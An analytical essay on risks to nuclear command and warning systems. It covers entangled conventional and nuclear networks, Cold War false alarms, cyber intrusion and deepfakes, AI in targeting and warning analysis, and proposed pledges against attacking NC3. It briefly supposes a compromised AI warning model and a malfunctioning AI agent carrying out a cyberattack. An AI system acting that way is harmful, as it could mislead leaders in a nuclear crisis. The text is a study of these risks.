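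Past conflicts give them some support. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons. India has used nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft in several clashes with Pakistan, including the Kargil conflict of 1999. In 1991 the United States and its allies destroyed much of Iraq's command system, yet Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

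A more recent case also seems to favour the sceptics. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields across Russia with 117 drones. Wan reports that the attack disabled an estimated 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but officials did not. This is better evidence than the Iraqi case because Russia lost part of its nuclear force. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow.

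Kroenig and Massa suggest that entanglement can prevent war. An attacker who wants to destroy China's nuclear DF-26s has to treat every DF-26 as a possible nuclear missile, which makes a disarming strike harder. A state may also avoid attacking shared systems for fear of nuclear escalation.

Most of their examples involve aircraft and missiles, not command systems. They acknowledge that there has been no large war between nuclear powers, and no attack that blinded a nuclear-armed state's command system. Bahney and Péczeli accept much of their case about weapons and shared bases. For instance, they think Russian leaders would probably understand that a raid on a mainly conventional base was not the start of a nuclear attack. But they consider threats to shared command and warning systems the main source of danger, because US, Russian and Chinese doctrines all call for attacks on such systems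 in a conventional war.

The argument about the bomber does not apply well to these systems either. The bomber's mission is over in minutes, but a warning network could be down for days, long enough for leaders to become frightened and act. They could respond in dangerous ways without deliberately striking first. Kroenig and Massa themselves find it plausible that putting forces on alert or delegating launch authority would make accidents more likely. They also wrote that no nuclear-armed state planned to automate or delegate launches in response to warning, but North Korea's 2022 law has since provided for an automatic strike.

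Systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces deter attack only if the rival believes that attacking them could lead to nuclear war. Kroenig and Massa doubt that such threats are credible, and advise the United States to keep shared Chinese and Russian systems on its target lists. If China relied on its mixed missile bases to discourage attack while the United States followed this advice, the two could enter a war with opposite expectations about which targets were off limits.

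Views in China and Russia may add to this danger. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) finds that specialists in both countries generally do not regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. The paper argues that this view makes such escalation more likely, because leaders have less reason to prepare for it in peacetime and may interpret ambiguous events in the worst way during a war. Li and Zhao, the two Chinese authors, have also written that China's policies make the risk somewhat smaller than many foreign experts believe. For example, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and most Chinese analysts trust that promise.

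Kroenig and Massa make a good case that a single incidental attack would be unlikely to provoke a deliberate nuclear strike, but their case that states can safely attack shared command systems is much weaker.

### Is the danger growing?

Changes in China's forces may make attacks on its sensors more dangerous. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, says China now uses large radars and infrared satellites so that it could retaliate before an enemy's first warheads exploded. A state that plans to launch on warning depends on such sensors, so losing them would be much more frightening for it than for a state that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating and can tolerate their loss for a while.

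New conventional weapons could have a similar effect in Russia. Acton explains that Russian warning radars would have difficulty detecting long-range hypersonic gliders, so satellites would be the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deploys such gliders with conventional warheads, it will have a reason to attack these satellites in a conventional war, though they may previously have served only nuclear forces.

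### Separating and dispersing systems

The United States is separating some nuclear and conventional systems while connecting others. The Space Force plans to use Evolved Strategic Satcom for nuclear forces and other satellites for conventional users. New, smaller missile-tracking satellites will disperse the tracking system, and an attacker would be less likely to blind them by accident. But they will track both regional and long-range missiles, so conventional and nuclear missions will still share them. CJADC2, the Pentagon's data-sharing project, aims to integrate nuclear command.

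Separating conventional and nuclear networks also has risks. Bahney and Péczeli point out that separation helps only if the rival knows about it and believes it. Suppose the United States builds a communications satellite only for nuclear orders, but Russia attacks it, thinking it also directs conventional missiles. American leaders would find that attack harder to explain as an ordinary act of war than an attack on a shared satellite.

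One proposal is to build warning satellites whose limits a rival could observe. A satellite with a small infrared sensor, or one in a very distant orbit, could detect a missile launch but would be of little use for conventional operations. Communications satellites are harder, because a state cannot easily prove that one will never carry conventional messages. Putting small nuclear communications packages on many ordinary satellites would be more resilient, since an attacker would have to disable many of them, but it would deliberately increase entanglement. The Belfer Center likewise concludes that every alternative involves tradeoffs.

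### Would AI help attackers avoid nuclear systems?

AI could help planners identify shared systems by comparing satellite images, procurement records and patterns of network traffic. For example, the comparison might show that a communications hub near an air base also connects to a missile headquarters, and a planner who had missed the connection could choose another target.

Whether this reduced the number of mistakes would depend on how commanders used the time they saved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of possible targets have a nuclear role. Human analysts check 100 targets and miss one of the five nuclear ones. In the same time, an AI system checks 1,000 and misses five of the 50.

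| Method | Targets checked | Nuclear targets identified | Nuclear targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 100 | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| AI, used to attack more targets | 1,000 | 45 of 50 | 5 |
| AI, used on the original 100 targets | 100 | 4.5 of 5, on average | 0.5, on average |

The AI system is twice as reliable per target, but commanders who attack everything it clears will hit five times as many nuclear systems by mistake. They would do better to use it to check a short list of targets more carefully, but in a fast-moving war they would be under strong pressure to attack more targets instead.

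Some connections would be hard to find even with extensive analysis. A backup link might carry nuclear orders only after the main links had failed, so its peacetime traffic would not reveal its nuclear role. Images of a DF-26 missile would not show whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional, although analysts might find clues by watching for convoys from warhead storage sites. A state could also make conventional sites look nuclear to discourage attacks on them, and a cautious AI system would then help protect those sites by treating them as nuclear.

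A reliable map of a rival's nuclear connections would also be dangerous. Planners could use it to avoid those systems, but they would also need it to attack them. If the rival discovered the mapping, it would have trouble believing that the purpose was restraint.

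## False or doubted warning of attack

A warning system can help start a war if it reports an attack that isn't happening, or if nobody believes it when it reports a real one. No public case shows an intruder causing either failure, so most of the evidence comes from accidents.

Missile warning systems routinely produce ambiguous signals. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) count 1,544 conference calls in 1979 that turned out to concern harmless events or changes to the sensors. Duty officers held another 78 about possible threats to North America, but brought in senior commanders only four times in 1979 and 1980. No one had ever convened the final type of conference, which includes the president.

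### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and its backup command post all showed a full-scale Soviet attack, because test data had entered the live system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says many accounts distort the cause by blaming a technician who loaded the wrong tape. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and its commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how the simulation reached the live display.

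The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack, according to *November 9, 1979*, a short Air Force history page. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says NORAD took six. Satellite data did not confirm the attack, and radar sites told the warning centre they saw no missiles. Meanwhile, at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that officers had doubts from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

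The alarm of 3 June 1980 began with a faulty chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructs what followed. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear after about three minutes, but more missiles then appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The alert lasted 33 minutes in all.

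Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. Podvig thinks the incident should have ended much sooner. The operators' checklists had no option for a display they didn't trust. When the fault returned three days later, Strategic Air Command sent its crews back to their bombers, although NORAD already knew that the system was producing false messages.

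Early on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missile launches from the United States. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think the satellite probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds near a missile base in Montana. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, other operators told him they had registered no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. He was not certain the alarm was false until 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

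On 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising from Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights and was about the size of an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had sent notice of the launch, but the Nuclear Museum says the notice went astray, most likely through a bureaucratic error. Tracking soon showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

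*The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) collects accounts that put the length of the alarm at anything from a few minutes to half an hour. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig rates the danger three out of ten, because Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory and its system is not designed to respond to a single missile. He also doubts that the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin that day. Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase, but he may have said so to remind the West that Russia was still a nuclear power. Podvig's view seems better supported.

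### Could someone cause a false alarm on purpose?

The 1979 alarm is the closest of the four to a successful deception, because all the command posts saw the same convincing attack. It proves that false data could enter NORAD's computers and reach every post at once, but not that an intruder could have put the data there. NORAD's own staff had supplied both the simulated attack and the access to the computers. An intruder would have had to get into the computers, invent a plausible attack, and either falsify what the radar sites saw or stop officers from checking with the sites.

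The 1980 fault would make a poor deception because its numbers were so inconsistent, though it might suit someone who only wanted to cause confusion. The 1983 alarm came from an alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that no attacker could arrange, but it shows that a computer can assign high confidence to a false alarm. Petrov told the BBC that the alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he became suspicious partly because it was so strong and clear.

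The 1995 case suggests a simpler method. An intruder who deleted a launch notice at an ordinary government office could make a harmless rocket look threatening without tampering with the warning system. But the intruder would need a suitable launch, and the alarm would probably end once radar had tracked the rocket's path.

### Why a warning needs two kinds of sensor

The US rule of confirming an attack with both infrared satellites and radar works because the two are rarely wrong for the same reason. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which produced a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would have detected no hot engines. In 1983 sunlight caused a Soviet satellite to give a false warning, and radar would have shown no missiles. Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently responded by watching the American missile fields from a second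 angle in space. That guards against reflections, but not against every error that infrared sensors share.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule achieves. Suppose each of two sensors wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 signals. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million signals (0.001 × 0.001). Now suppose both sensors feed a single hub that drives both displays and shows a false attack on both once in 10,000 signals.

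| Arrangement | Chance of a false attack report per signal | Frequency with 2,000 signals a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | Twice a year |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in 500 years |
| Two sensors feeding one unreliable hub | About 1 in 10,000 | Once in five years |
| Two sensors feeding a hub that an intruder controls | Up to the intruder | Up to the intruder |

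Better sensors would hardly improve the third row, because even perfect sensors wouldn't prevent the hub's own errors. Officers need a way to see the data before it reaches the hub. Strategic Air Command had this in 1980, because the satellites and one type of radar reported to it both directly and through NORAD. But its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. After the June alarms, new instructions required the officer, under most conditions, to compare the two sets of data first.

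Requiring two sensors to agree also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each sensor misses one attack in a hundred, a system that needs reports from both will miss about two in a hundred. Someone who wanted to hide an attack would have to blind only one of them.

### When officers doubt a true warning

Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews who handled the false data of 1980 could have handled a real attack if stray data had come before it. Podvig reads this as an early description of a cyberattack. He adds that operators who have learned to expect such cyberattacks might judge real data differently.

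An attacker could try to cause false alarms until officers stopped reacting to them. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were not rare and described a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". GAO found in 1985 that false events continued despite NORAD's repairs. But when bomber crews started their engines again on 6 June 1980, they were, if anything, reacting too readily.

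A government that disbelieves a true warning loses the chance to launch before the warheads land. If it has submarines at sea, it can still retaliate, so wrongly doubting a warning is a much smaller mistake than wrongly acting on one. Doubting a warning is riskier for a state that keeps most of its weapons at known bases on land, because an attack could destroy them.

Schneider thinks command posts are the most dangerous targets for a cyberattack but also the hardest to reach. She ranks attacks on trust in data as the greatest danger overall because they are more likely to succeed. The less operators understand how the software combines the data, the more easily one piece of false data could lead them to reject all of it. Leaders who feared for their command systems might already have put forces on alert or given lower commanders authority to launch. In those conditions, confusion or panic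 could lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons.

Schneider also sees reason for optimism in Cold War false alarms and her wargame, which suggest that people are "overly cautious about nuclear false alarms", especially when they know their systems are vulnerable to hacking. People have sometimes shown this caution in a crisis. Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, reports that a false signal sent nuclear-armed bombers to their runways during the Berlin crisis of 1961, but none took off.

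Leaders who are cautious about launching may still take other risky steps. Some wargame teams that knew their command system was vulnerable planned to delegate or automate the launch decision. The four main alarms were also short, and officers could usually check them against other working sensors. Schneider worries about a leader who spends days in a nuclear crisis unsure whether any of the data is genuine, but no such case is publicly known, so the historical record cannot confirm her ranking, though it is plausible.

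### Forged voices, images and messages

AI can now imitate a person's voice or face convincingly. A forged voice alone should not be enough to launch a US missile, because crews need a coded order they can authenticate. But leaders also learn about a crisis from phone calls, text messages, news broadcasts and social media, which have much weaker checks.

In June 2025 an impostor posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent AI-generated voice and text messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable that reached the press. The attempts apparently failed. Schneider mentions that an intruder might insert deepfakes into a military radio relay, but ordinary channels like those the impostor used are much easier to reach.

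Forgeries may matter most by changing how officers interpret a warning. Petrov asked himself whether the alarm made sense as the start of a war, and the officers of 1979 knew that relations were calm. If a forged video of a rival's president announcing an attack had been circulating at the time, it might not have persuaded anyone by itself, but it would have removed a reason to doubt the alarm. A forgery and a false alarm would be unlikely to coincide by chance in peacetime, but they could easily do so in a long crisis with many forgeries.

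Leaders who expect forgeries may also reject genuine messages. If a government called its rival to say that a missile launch was an accident, the rival might suspect that the call was faked. An authenticated line would confirm who was calling but not whether the caller was telling the truth.

### Would AI catch the error or spread it?

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to use AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss. It also reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or spot a sensor that is behaving oddly. Agahi warns that such systems may lack the political and military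 context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

The four alarms give some idea of how much this would help. Software that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the sensor data would have caught the 1980 fault at once, without AI. The 1979 simulation looked like a real attack, so an AI system given only the hub's data might well have classified it as one. The 1983 reflections were new to the Soviet system, so its designers might have had no examples to train a model on. In 1995, even the best analysis of the radar data would still have shown a large rocket, because the information needed to identify it as harmless was in a letter.

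Podvig worries that officers might struggle to check an AI assessment. In 1980, Strategic Air Command could call NORAD and ask whether the sensors had detected anything. If the screen had shown an AI system's overall judgement, NORAD staff might not have known how it was produced either. An attacker who had compromised the AI model could exploit this. Officers could question the system more easily if it also displayed each sensor's raw readings.

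### More time or better software

Every false alarm described here ended because someone had time to check it or wait. Extra time helps whether the cause is a faulty chip, a forged message or an intruder, whereas better software helps only if its designers anticipated the particular error. A US president would have roughly seven minutes to decide, about as long as NORAD needed in 1979 to be confident that there was no attack.

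Suppose, purely for illustration, that routine checks expose half of the remaining false alarms every four minutes. If leaders had seven minutes to decide, about 30 percent of false alarms would still be undetected at the deadline, compared with about 7 percent if they had 15 minutes. Software that halved the number of false alarms would reduce the number left undetected as much as four more minutes of decision time would. A deliberate deception might go undetected longer than an accidental false alarm, because the intruder could keep falsifying the evidence. Even so, a false report of incoming missiles loses credibility once the predicted impact time passes without an explosion.

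Governments can gain time by giving up the option to launch on warning. Wright argued in 2015 that the United States could safely do so because its submarines would still carry about 1,050 warheads if Russia destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles. Officials objected that taking missiles off alert could cause a race to put them back on alert in a crisis. Wright replied that without plans to launch on warning, neither side would have a reason to race.

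His argument is strong for a state whose submarines and command links would survive an attack, but weaker for one that expects to lose its leaders or its few missiles in the first strike. Delegating launch authority to gain time would bring its own risks. The Arms Control Association noted in 2019 that the American and Russian presidents still had the option to retaliate before an attack was confirmed.

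Software that analyzes a warning faster leaves leaders more time to think, but a government could instead use the minutes saved to launch sooner. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority needs operational safeguards to be meaningful. One safeguard could be a minimum period for checking a warning, although a leader who believed that missiles were about to land might ignore it.

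## Agreements not to attack nuclear command networks

A government can lengthen its own decision time, but it cannot by itself stop a rival from trying to break into its warning systems. Since 2014, several groups of specialists have proposed that nuclear-armed states promise to leave one another's nuclear command networks alone. As of early December 2026, no two of these states appear to have made a formal promise specifically about cyberattacks on these networks.

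### The proposals

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made an early proposal of this kind in a 2014 study for the think tank CNAS. He wanted the United States, Russia and China to renounce cyberattacks on each other's civilian infrastructure and nuclear command systems (Marks 2014, *CNAS*). In conference slides titled *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, Danzig (2015) argues that the United States should want China to be sure it can retaliate, because otherwise China may panic and strike first. China has the same interest in American confidence, so both should want to stay out of the computers that support each other's arsenals.

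Scott Malcomson, a scholar at the think tank New America, proposed a similar three-way agreement in 2018. According to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018), he thought the three countries could start by promising not to disable each other's nuclear systems and might later share intelligence about outsiders who tried to do so. In February 2019, current and former officials from the United States, Europe and Russia called for dialogue on cyber threats to NC3. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had included a chapter on cyber threats to nuclear weapons in a 2017 volume.

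Two later studies are much more detailed. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) reports on several years of talks between the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. It discusses promising not to intrude into "core" NC3, having top leaders approve operations, protecting important satellites, and controlling third parties.

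The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held unofficial talks between American and Russian specialists from 2019 to 2021. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) presents the resulting proposals. The two countries would agree not to hack each other's nuclear weapons, delivery vehicles, warning systems or suppliers, and not to spy on nuclear command networks by hacking. They would also promise not to interfere with the nuclear enterprise of any country that complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This promise would apparently leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

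### Four different promises

The proposals mix four promises that would work quite differently.

| Promise | Would states gain by keeping it? | Could the other side see a breach? | What if espionage continues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption of NC3 | Probably in peacetime, less clearly once war seems likely | Often only after the damage, which may look like a fault | The promise allows it, so intruders keep their access |
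| No intrusion into NC3 at all | Yes, if avoiding alarm is worth more than the lost intelligence | Sometimes, because finding the rival's intruder is enough | Every discovery is also a broken promise |
| No attack on systems that nuclear and conventional forces share | Yes in a crisis, much less in a conventional war | Usually if a satellite explodes, less often if a computer fails | States would probably allow it, since a ban would cover much ordinary military spying |
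| No operation without the approval of the head of state or government | Yes, because leaders have their own reasons to want control | No, because approval happens in secret | It continues, but a leader has weighed the risk |

Of the possible agreements, a promise not to disrupt NC3 would restrict intelligence services the least, but it would do almost nothing to help states tell espionage from preparation for attack. A state could spend years installing code in a rival's warning network and break the promise only when it used that code to disrupt the network.

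A ban on all intrusion would avoid that problem, but governments would have to give up a source of intelligence. NTI thinks the loss would not matter much, because information stolen from these networks is unlikely to be decisive. Perkovich and colleagues say such intelligence would be highly valuable, particularly if it showed a rival was preparing to launch. Governments seem likely to agree with Perkovich and colleagues, since an agency that had gained such access would be very reluctant to give it up.

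A partly successful ban could also make each remaining intrusion more alarming. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 20 of every 1,000 intrusions are preparations for attack and the rest are espionage. If a ban stopped 900 of the espionage operations but none of the preparations, 20 of the remaining 100 intrusions would be preparations for attack. Each intrusion that a victim found would then be ten times as likely to be preparation for an attack. The ban would avoid this effect if it stopped at least as large a share of attack preparations as of espionage operations.

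Protecting shared systems would address the incidental attacks that Acton fears in a conventional war, but it would also mean giving up attacks that commanders may consider essential. In Acton's Baltic scenario, for instance, Russia would have to spare satellites that were helping NATO shoot down its missiles. Perkovich and colleagues suggest a narrower promise that covers only important satellites and might ban some methods while allowing others. For example, states could ban spoofing, which feeds a system false signals, but allow jamming. That would at least protect leaders from false signals of an attack, though jamming might still deprive them of warning data.

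Proposals to require high-level approval for cyber operations differ in scope. NTI would require it for any operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent, while Perkovich and colleagues concentrate on intentional attacks during a conflict. Acton would have heads of government approve any cyber operation against NC3, including shared networks. The broader proposals would catch more mistakes, but officials would have to recognise in advance which operations could reach a nuclear system.

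A promise that only the president can authorise intrusions into nuclear command networks has a drawback if the victim discovers one. The government could hardly blame a lower-ranking officer, so the victim would have more reason to see the intrusion as a deliberate act by the country's leader.

### Why inspectors could not check

Inspectors checking a network for hidden intruders would need access to its layout, software and security logs. If they came from the rival state, they would learn much of what their own hackers needed to know. By contrast, arms inspectors can count the warheads on a missile without making the missile much easier to destroy.

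Inspecting the other side's hackers would work no better, because an exploit is a small file that an agency can copy and hide, and finding none in one office would not show there were none elsewhere. Researchers from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, whose objections Nextgov summarises, add that a cyber capability depends mostly on people's skill, which is much harder to control than uranium or plutonium. They also note that the technology changes quickly and that attacks are hard to attribute.

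Even defining what the promise protects could expose a weakness. Perkovich and colleagues offer three ways to do it:

- The two states could agree on a general description of core NC3, such as command posts, warning satellites and the links between them. This reveals little, but leaves room for argument about particular systems.
- Each state could give the other a list of systems that are off limits. A list is clearer, but it would also be a useful guide for an attacker.
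- The states could exchange no details. A state that found the other's intruder in an important system would ask it to leave, and the intruder would have to withdraw at once or give a convincing explanation.

India and Pakistan have set a precedent by exchanging lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's facilities. But the agreement covers sites such as reactors and enrichment plants, whose locations are hard to hide, so a list of command links would reveal much more.

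The third method reveals the least, but the defender has to admit finding the intruder and can no longer secretly watch the intruder or feed it false information. In a crisis, though, a prompt request to leave followed by a prompt withdrawal could be more reassuring than a list or a description. NTI concludes that it may be impossible to verify any of these measures with confidence, and recommends exchanging information and building trust instead.

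### Would an unverifiable promise be worth making?

Acton argues that states could enforce a ban on intrusion without verifying compliance. A government considering breaking the ban would know that its rival was searching its own networks for intrusions, might find one, and could respond in kind.

This deterrent is stronger the longer an intruder has to stay hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that a defender has a 15 percent chance each year of finding an intruder and tracing it to the right country. An intruder who needed five years of access would face about a 56 percent chance of exposure (1 − 0.85^5), compared with just over 1 percent for one who could break in and attack within a month. If AI greatly shortened the preparation for an attack, the risk of detection would do much less to deter violations of the ban.

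Responding in kind to a breach is also an awkward punishment, because it means another intrusion into a nuclear command network. It might work in peacetime, but in a crisis it could cause the alarm that the ban was supposed to prevent. A weaker state might not be able to do it. Public exposure or economic sanctions would be safer, though perhaps weaker deterrents.

Some evidence suggests that unverified promises can change how states use cyber operations. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would hack to steal intellectual property for the benefit of its companies. Three years later, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center found that there was less Chinese cyber activity than before the agreement, and that most of it targeted defence contractors and technology and communications firms. Acton reads this as substantial but imperfect compliance.

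The comparison is only partly encouraging. Many companies were watching for theft of their secrets, and a few violations would not have endangered either country, whereas a single undiscovered violation in a nuclear network could matter a great deal. But, as Acton says, governments have a stronger reason to keep a promise that helps prevent nuclear war than one that protects commercial secrets.

A promise could also help inside the government that makes it. Perkovich and colleagues observe that the people who run nuclear command and those who plan cyber operations usually work in separate, secretive groups. Officials who propose an intrusion may not know how it would look to the other side's nuclear specialists. Even if other countries could not verify compliance, a formal ban would give lawyers and senior officials a reason to ask how an intrusion would look before anyone carried it out.

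### The case against a pledge

Danzig's argument depends on each state wanting its rival to be able to retaliate, and the United States has not clearly accepted that China should be able to. Perkovich and colleagues explain that Washington has not based its China policy on mutual vulnerability, partly because its Asian allies worry that it would be less willing to defend them if China could destroy American cities. A government that still hopes to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack has a reason to keep the option of cyberattacks on China's nuclear command networks.

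Lindsay accepts that it may be reasonable, or even desirable, to have such options in case deterrence fails, but he wants leaders to weigh them consciously against the risk that they make deterrence more likely to fail. Leaders might also find a promise not to attack hard to keep in a crisis, judging by how eagerly players used their exploits in Schneider and colleagues' wargame.

In the US-Chinese study, the Chinese participants generally welcomed a ban on intrusion into core NC3, while most of the Americans considered it unwise or impractical. The Americans expected China to start any conflict, feared that the ban would weaken deterrence, and doubted that China would honour it. Some Chinese participants said that China was not inclined to attack American nuclear command because it probably could not carry out such attacks as effectively as the United States could. If so, China would have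 given up little by accepting the ban.

The positions reversed on a promise to restrain third parties, such as hackers who operate from a country's territory or use tools its government developed. American specialists favoured this promise, while Chinese specialists doubted it was feasible. Each group seems to have preferred the promise that would constrain the other side more, although political conditions at the time may explain some of the difference.

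Shared networks complicate a ban even for states that want one. The general description of core NC3 that Perkovich and colleagues suggest could include the power supplies of command posts. A ban that covered every power station and telephone exchange that nuclear forces rely on would protect a large part of the civilian economy, and few military planners would accept it in wartime. A narrower ban would let attackers target the systems it left out. NTI wants states to separate nuclear systems from conventional and civilian ones where they can, but concedes that complete separation would be expensive.

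A pledge might also make officials complacent. If they believed their main rival had stopped trying to break in, they might put off expensive repairs or pay less attention to other intruders. NTI tries to avoid this by combining its pledge with better defences and fail-safe reviews. That seems the right approach, because a pledge between two countries would not bind anyone else. If North Korea broke into an American warning centre during a crisis with China, a US-Chinese pledge would help only if American officials believed China's denial.

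These objections are strongest against a ban on all intrusion or on attacking shared systems in wartime, and much weaker against requiring high-level approval, which would not remove any military option.

### What governments have agreed

The closest thing to an existing rule against attacking nuclear command networks is a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on accidental nuclear war. Each country agreed to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording is broad enough to include hacking, but the agreement requires only notification and does not prohibit the interference.

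| Agreement | What it covers | Does it restrain cyberattacks on NC3? |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet accident agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of dangerous interference with warning systems | No, but it requires states to report them |
| US-Russian cyber hotline, 2013 | Communication about serious cyber incidents | No, but officials could use it to discuss one |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
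| US-Chinese AI incident channel, September 2026 | Communication about AI incidents | No, and the announcements do not mention NC3 |
| Trump-Xi talks, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | No |

In June 2013, the United States and Russia set up a direct telephone line between senior officials for cyber crises. They also agreed to send messages about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, which already handled arms control notices. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants both governments to use these channels within hours of a suspected incident and to settle in advance what kinds of technical detail they will share. It warns that the links between the centres might not survive a nuclear crisis.

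The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons. A state could honour it and still hack its rival's warning satellites, leaving the rival's human leader to decide based on false information.

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from China's official news agency, also reports the channel. None of the quoted statements defines an incident. A cyberattack by a malfunctioning AI agent might qualify, but one by human hackers probably would not.

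ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. This part of the agreement could prove more useful for nuclear command, because the two countries could use a military channel whether or not AI had caused the problem.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Voice of America, the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would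 work. The prospects for a more detailed agreement are unclear, since Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders as divided over international rules for AI.

In 2015, Russia and China made a general promise not to carry out cyberattacks on each other. The promise presumably covers nuclear command networks, but the United States, the main nuclear rival of both countries, is not part of it.

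### Steps that need no treaty

A government could declare on its own that it will not hack other countries' nuclear command systems, which NTI calls a "non-targeting pledge". Rivals might not believe the pledge, but the government would risk embarrassment if caught breaking it. Perkovich and colleagues suggest a more modest declaration, in which each side says it would regard interference with its NC3 as a grave threat and understands that the other would too. Leaders could convey this privately, and neither side would have to give up any capability.

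Governments could also limit which cyberattacks they threaten to answer with nuclear weapons. NTI proposes that the United States and Russia stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for attacks that severely damage nuclear command or warning systems. That exception would preserve the threats most relevant to NC3, but a government could still clarify them by stating that discovering espionage alone would not trigger nuclear retaliation.

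Internal rules for approving cyber operations are probably the most practical step. Perkovich and colleagues want officials to consider how an operation might spread, how other countries would react if they found it, and whether it is legal. Acton recommends including specialists on foreign leaders in the process, as well as hackers and military planners. In his proposal, the president would decide on any operation that directly affected another country's nuclear command systems, and advisers would have to offer at least one alternative that left those systems alone. A leader with ten minutes to decide might approve the planners' favourite option, so having a real alternative could matter more than requiring the president's approval. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) also argue that governments should urgently take unilateral steps, starting with making their own officials aware of the risks.

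Better communication could help after an intrusion or a false alarm. In June 2000, the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share missile-warning data around the clock. An officer who saw an unexpected missile could have asked the other side about it. After more than a decade of effort, the centre had still not opened because the two countries disagreed over taxes and legal liability, and Russia objected to US missile defence.

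NTI suggests reviving the idea online and inviting China to join. A shared database of publicly announced launches would be a simpler start, and might have helped Russian officers identify the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Intruders could tamper with the database, so each country would need its own copy and a way to confirm important entries by telephone.

Leaders also need a link that works when ordinary networks have failed or nobody trusts them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, is developing CATALINK for this purpose. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes it as a resilient global communications system to prevent conflict from starting or escalating. A reliable link would let a leader deny responsibility for an attack or ask for an explanation.

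### AI agents and unordered intrusions

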